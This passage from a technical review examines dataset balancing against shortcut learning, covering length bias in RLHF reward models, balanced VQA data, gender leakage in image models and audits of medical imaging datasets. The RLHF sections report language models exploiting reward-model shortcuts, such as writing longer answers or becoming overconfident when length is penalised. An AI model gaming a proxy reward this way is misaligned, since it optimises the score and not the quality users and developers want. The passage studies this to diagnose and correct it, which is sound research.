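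Accuracy often, but not always, fell when the flaw became more common. DPO and KTO were more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic at both levels of the flaw. Supervised fine-tuning was more accurate on most of the document questions, at about 40% to 48% compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Accuracy on two of the three instruction tasks was so low throughout that their results are little evidence about shortcuts.

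The comparison has no model trained on balanced data, and the 10% condition can't replace it. If a date appears in the preferred answer of 10% of the pairs and never in a rejected one, it is rare but always identifies the preferred answer. In balanced data, it would appear equally often in rejected answers. Without a model trained on such data, a method's low accuracy at both levels could reflect either the shortcut or the difficulty of the task. Reweighting can't balance the narrow datasets, because if no training answer exceeds 5, there are no larger answers to upweight.

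### Balancing answer pairs by length

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model first learns to score the answers people preferred above those they rejected. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. If people usually preferred the longer answer, the reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut, and the language model then learns to write long answers.

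Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains automatically generated dialogues. The longer answer is preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

They balance the data by applying group subsampling to pairs of answers. They sort the pairs into bins by the difference in length between the two answers, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). For example, if pairs whose preferred answer is 20 tokens longer outnumber pairs whose preferred answer is 20 tokens shorter, they randomly discard pairs of the first kind until the numbers match. The difference in length then no longer predicts which answer people preferred.

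They compared balancing with two other changes to the training data. One keeps only the half of the pairs that an earlier reward model was least confident about. The other adds pairs in which the "rejected" answer is a good answer to a different question, so the model has to learn whether an answer fits its question. The table shows each reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences, then the correlation between its scores and answer length among eight answers to the same question.

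| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Added mismatched answers | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing removed the link between score and length, but accuracy fell by eight to nine points. Some of this drop may come from losing the shortcut, because favouring long answers raises accuracy if people preferred the longer answer in most test pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly notes that a length-biased model trivially achieves high accuracy where the preferred answer is longer. Accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer is a fairer measure, similar to worst-group accuracy. On WebGPT,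 however, the balanced model was barely better than guessing, so it had learned little to replace length as a predictor of preference.

On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 after balancing. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy pairs, for which the length rule works, dominate training. They found that reward models gave low-confidence predictions on most pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Alternatively, the reward model may favour something that correlates with length, such as detail, which can still predict preferences after balancing.

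Singhal and colleagues also trained language models with these reward models and had simulated judges compare the answers with those from the standard procedure. On Stack, balancing reduced the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, fewer than the 203 before reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the balanced version only 44% of the time. Adding mismatched answers, a method that doesn't target length, gave preference rates of 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD, so balancing was not a ceiling for it.

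It is also less clear that a reward should ignore length entirely. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward based only on length, up to a target, it beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, close to the 58% achieved with the standard reward model. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model achieved only 48%. Training for length therefore apparently changed other features of the answers too, perhaps making them more descriptive.

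### Later methods against length bias

Later work still uses length balancing, but often alongside other methods. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) divides the pairs by whether the preferred answer is shorter and draws a balanced sample from the two groups. It also adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage the reward model from fitting length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists balanced data as one of several remedies. Another is ODIN, in which the reward model produces separate scores for quality and length, and developers discard the length score before training the language model. Unlike subsampling, ODIN keeps all the pairs.

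*One Bias After Another* (2026) cites a 2025 observation that methods for reducing length bias often overcorrect, which harms later performance. It proposes that a reward model should not prefer a wrong answer to a right one because of wordiness alone, a more precise goal than making scores independent of length. The test uses school maths problems, whose correct answers can be short or long. This test measures the effect of length directly and needs no balanced reference model. The paper reports that using a linear probe to remove a bias from the reward model's internal representation closed the gaps without lowering accuracy.

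Even a reward model that ignores length can cause new problems once a language model trains against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with penalties of different strengths on the number of tokens. The penalties shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. The same training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

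An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to length and 0.5 to confident language. Both features have a variance of 1 and a normal distribution, and their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers contain more caveats. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of that penalty. With β = 1, the average of each feature rises by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight:

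| | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on length 1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Weight on length 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

The weight on confidence is the same in both rows. At first, the pressure for longer answers offsets it, because longer answers contain more caveats. Removing that pressure makes the answers shorter and more confident. The UrbanCars results had a similar explanation, since the background stopped offsetting a misleading object once it no longer predicted the label. Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty rather than balanced data, so their experiment doesn't show that balancing has this side effect. But the calculation applies however developers remove the weight on length.

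Testing the reward model on a fixed collection of answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shift appears only in the answers the language model produces after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and measuring changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or overcorrecting.

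## Studies of medical and visual question-answering data

Most of the datasets discussed so far have one labelled shortcut, which researchers often built in on purpose. Data collected for practical tasks can contain many regularities that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried balancing some of these datasets but have only looked for shortcuts in others, so it remains open whether balancing would help for those.

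### A second image for every question

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. In the VQA dataset, which has about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 questions, the answer can often be guessed from the wording of the question alone. "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy, because the people who wrote the questions could see the photograph and tended to ask about things in it.

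Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, set out to balance this shortcut. Doing so requires each question to have different answers for different photographs. Making all answers equally common, a form of class balancing, would leave the shortcut in place because questions that begin "Is there a clock" would still usually have the answer "yes". Reweighting can't provide the different answers if the dataset contains a question with only one photograph.

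Goyal and colleagues therefore collected about 479,000 new examples. Workers saw a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. They picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people answered the question for that photograph.

The table gives the accuracy of one model that receives only the question and three that also receive the photograph. MCB had won the dataset's 2016 competition. The third column gives results after training on a balanced set about as large as the original, and the fourth gives results after training on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large.

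| | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training (same size), balanced test | Balanced training (full), balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| LSTM with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Co-attention | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On the balanced test, the question-only model lost 6.8 points of accuracy and the other three models lost 6.1 to 6.8, so their lead over it hardly changed. Training on balanced data increased their lead. MCB's grew from 12.8 points to 14.6 with the same amount of data, and to 16.1 with the full set. But most of MCB's improvement in accuracy came from the extra data. Balancing alone added 1.9 points, and doubling the training set added another 3.1.

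The wording of the questions still helped predict the answers after balancing. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, such as one about the colour of a banana. The strongest links between question and answer were probably the hardest to balance, since photographs that break them are rare. For about 9% of the questions, the answer was the same for the new photograph as for the old one. These figures imply that a model could in principle answer up to about 60% of the questions in the balanced data correctly without seeing any photographs.

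The pairs also show directly how much a model uses the image. After training on the original data, the co-attention model gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and was right about both in 13.5%. Training on the balanced data lowered the first figure to 49.4%, still about half the pairs, and raised the second to 17.7%.

### Gender information in a model's outputs

Photographs of people contain many details that correlate with gender, and most datasets label only a few of them. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether gender can still be predicted from a model's outputs after gender is balanced against the task labels. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and actions such as cooking in the imSitu collection.

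To measure what they call leakage, they trained a second network to predict the gender of the person in a photograph from either the correct task labels alone (dataset leakage) or the first model's output scores alone (model leakage). They trained and tested this network on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Comparing model leakage directly with dataset leakage would be unfair because the model's mistakes can hide gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore changed some of the correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then measured dataset leakage again. Amplification is model leakage minus this adjusted figure. F1, in the last row, combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

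| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| Adjusted dataset leakage | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Model leakage | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

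Balancing nearly removed the gender information from the labels, but amplification stayed about the same. Model leakage fell by 7.2 points on COCO and 2.1 on imSitu.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the remaining leakage comes from unlabeled features, such as children in cooking scenes. Suppose, with invented figures, that children appear in 40% of the photographs of women cooking and 20% of those of men cooking, and half as often when the person is doing something else. With equal numbers of men and women, children appear in 30% of the cooking photographs and 15% of the others. A child is therefore evidence of cooking even in balanced data, and a model that uses this evidence will predict cooking more often for women.

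One experiment supports this explanation. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues covered every person in the original COCO photographs with a black box, amplification fell to 5.29 points but did not disappear, so the surroundings must also have revealed gender.

Part of the measured amplification may come from the measurement method. The second network receives the model's exact scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and scores can carry more information. A model could give slightly different scores to men and women without changing its prediction. Leakage also doesn't show whether the model is less accurate for one gender.

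Adversarial training reduced amplification more than balancing did. This method trains a network to predict gender from the model's internal features and trains the model to make that prediction fail. On the original COCO data, it lowered amplification to 4.57 points, while F1 fell only from 53.75 to 52.54. Combining it with balancing lowered amplification to 2.51 points, but F1 fell to 38.98, mostly because the balanced set is small.

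### Testing within groups of patients

Some medical models predict a tumour's mutations from microscope images, which could be faster and cheaper than molecular testing. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study of such models, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, that used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a model can predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI.

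The researchers tested the models within subgroups, such as only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers, and accuracy fell substantially. An invented example shows why this test exposes a shortcut. Suppose 120 of 200 tumours with MSI have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of 800 tumours without MSI. A model that detects only MSI would have an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83, meaning that it would score a random mutated tumour above a random unmutated one 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either subgroup, the same model gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

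Stratified testing holds the suspected shortcut fixed during evaluation without changing the model, whereas balanced training changes what the model learns. Worst-group accuracy is also a stratified test, in which the examples in each group share both a label and a shortcut value.

Lower accuracy within subgroups doesn't prove that balancing would help. If a BRAF mutation has no visible effects on tissue apart from those that go with MSI, a model trained on balanced data would have nothing else to learn. Some subgroups may also be harder for any model, for instance because high-grade tumours look alike. Training a model on balanced data and repeating the subgroup tests would help separate these explanations.

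The Warwick researchers also compared the models with a baseline that used only tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. On some tasks, the models reached just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the baseline. Like the best guess from the shortcut alone in the standard benchmarks, this baseline shows how much of a model's accuracy could come from one known feature.

### Ranking possible shortcuts before training

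Stratified testing requires researchers to suspect a particular feature. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose a method, G-AUDIT, that ranks all the recorded attributes of a dataset before anyone trains a model for the task. It gives each attribute two scores:

- Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is the uncertainty about the label Y minus the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known, with an adjustment for the number of categories.
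- Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image, text or table that the model will see.

An attribute can become a shortcut only if the model can detect it from the input and it is linked to the label. Without that link, using the attribute brings no benefit.

Tests of detectability can mislead, because a network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease. When the disease determines how the image looks, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network for each label, so that the network can't use differences between labels to guess the attribute. They don't do this when the inputs determine the label, as when a patient's condition affects survival, because separating the data by label would then create false links. For example, two unrelated causes of death can appear related among patients who died.

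They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

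The three attributes with the highest risk describe the photograph rather than the patient. Networks could recover an image's original height and width even after Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, and a developer who balanced the data only by age, sex and skin colour would leave them unbalanced.

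When two labels are equally common, a two-valued attribute has a utility of 0.05 if it matches the label about 63% of the time. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied how strongly it was linked to the label in the training data, and then reversed the link in the test images. When the mark's utility equaled that of the top three attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark is perfectly visible and always misleading in the test.

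The ranking gives developers hypotheses to check. For example, age has a fairly high utility, but it may be legitimate evidence about cancer, and only someone who knows the field can decide whether it is. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced an earlier version of the method and used hundreds of trained models to check that the method finds almost invisible artefacts. Neither the ranking nor this check shows that balancing the data would remove the risk. G-AUDIT also can't rank an attribute that nobody recorded.

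Drenkow and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical records, where the task was to identify stigmatising language about patients. In two of three versions of the task, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. Specialty was linked to both, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Balancing race and sex could leave specialty as a shortcut, and balancing every combination of race, sex and specialty would be impossible because some have no patients.

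### Balanced and skewed models of the same scans

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use a model trained on balanced data to find where in an image a shortcut lies. Their method, OSCAR, compares this model with one trained for the same task on the suspect data and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as sex.

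For each model, OSCAR estimates how strongly every region of an image influences the output, ranks the regions, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then correlates the suspect model's ranking with the sex model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranking explains. A high correlation suggests that the suspect model relies on regions that reveal sex and that the task doesn't require.

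Achara and colleagues tested this on CelebA, on chest X-rays labeled for fluid around the lungs, and on brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They created the skew themselves. The X-ray training set had 4,975 women with fluid, 4,975 men without it, 25 women without it and 25 men with it, so sex matched the label in 99.5% of images. The correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three datasets.

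They then increased each minority group in steps from 25 to 2,000 out of 10,000 images. Worst-group accuracy rose and the correlation fell, to about zero on the X-rays and below zero on CelebA. Unlike G-AUDIT, this experiment shows that better balance reduces a shortcut in medical images, although the original skew was far stronger than most that occur naturally.

The balanced models still contained nearly as much information about sex as the skewed ones. On the X-rays, a linear classifier could predict sex from the features of a ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.924 after skewed training and 0.909 after balanced training, even though the balanced model's worst-group accuracy was much higher. Like Deng and colleagues, Achara and colleagues conclude that such leakage doesn't prove a model uses a shortcut. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured leakage in the output scores, which are closer to the decision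 than the internal features, so this doesn't directly contradict their work.

Achara and colleagues argue that an audit is useful even to a developer who already has a balanced model. Balancing often means discarding data, and an audit can show whether the imbalance does enough harm to justify that loss. They also tried to correct the skewed models without retraining, by reducing the influence of regions that OSCAR linked to sex and increasing the influence of regions linked to the task. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% on CelebA, but only from 25.9% to 30.3% on the X-rays. The signs of sex in an X-ray seem to be spread across the image, which makes them hard to mask.

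All the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Another hospital may use different scanners or treat different patients, which can change how the images in each group look. A model that does well on balanced data from one source could fail there, as in the example of portraits with different lighting, so the gain from balancing would need to be tested separately at the second hospital.
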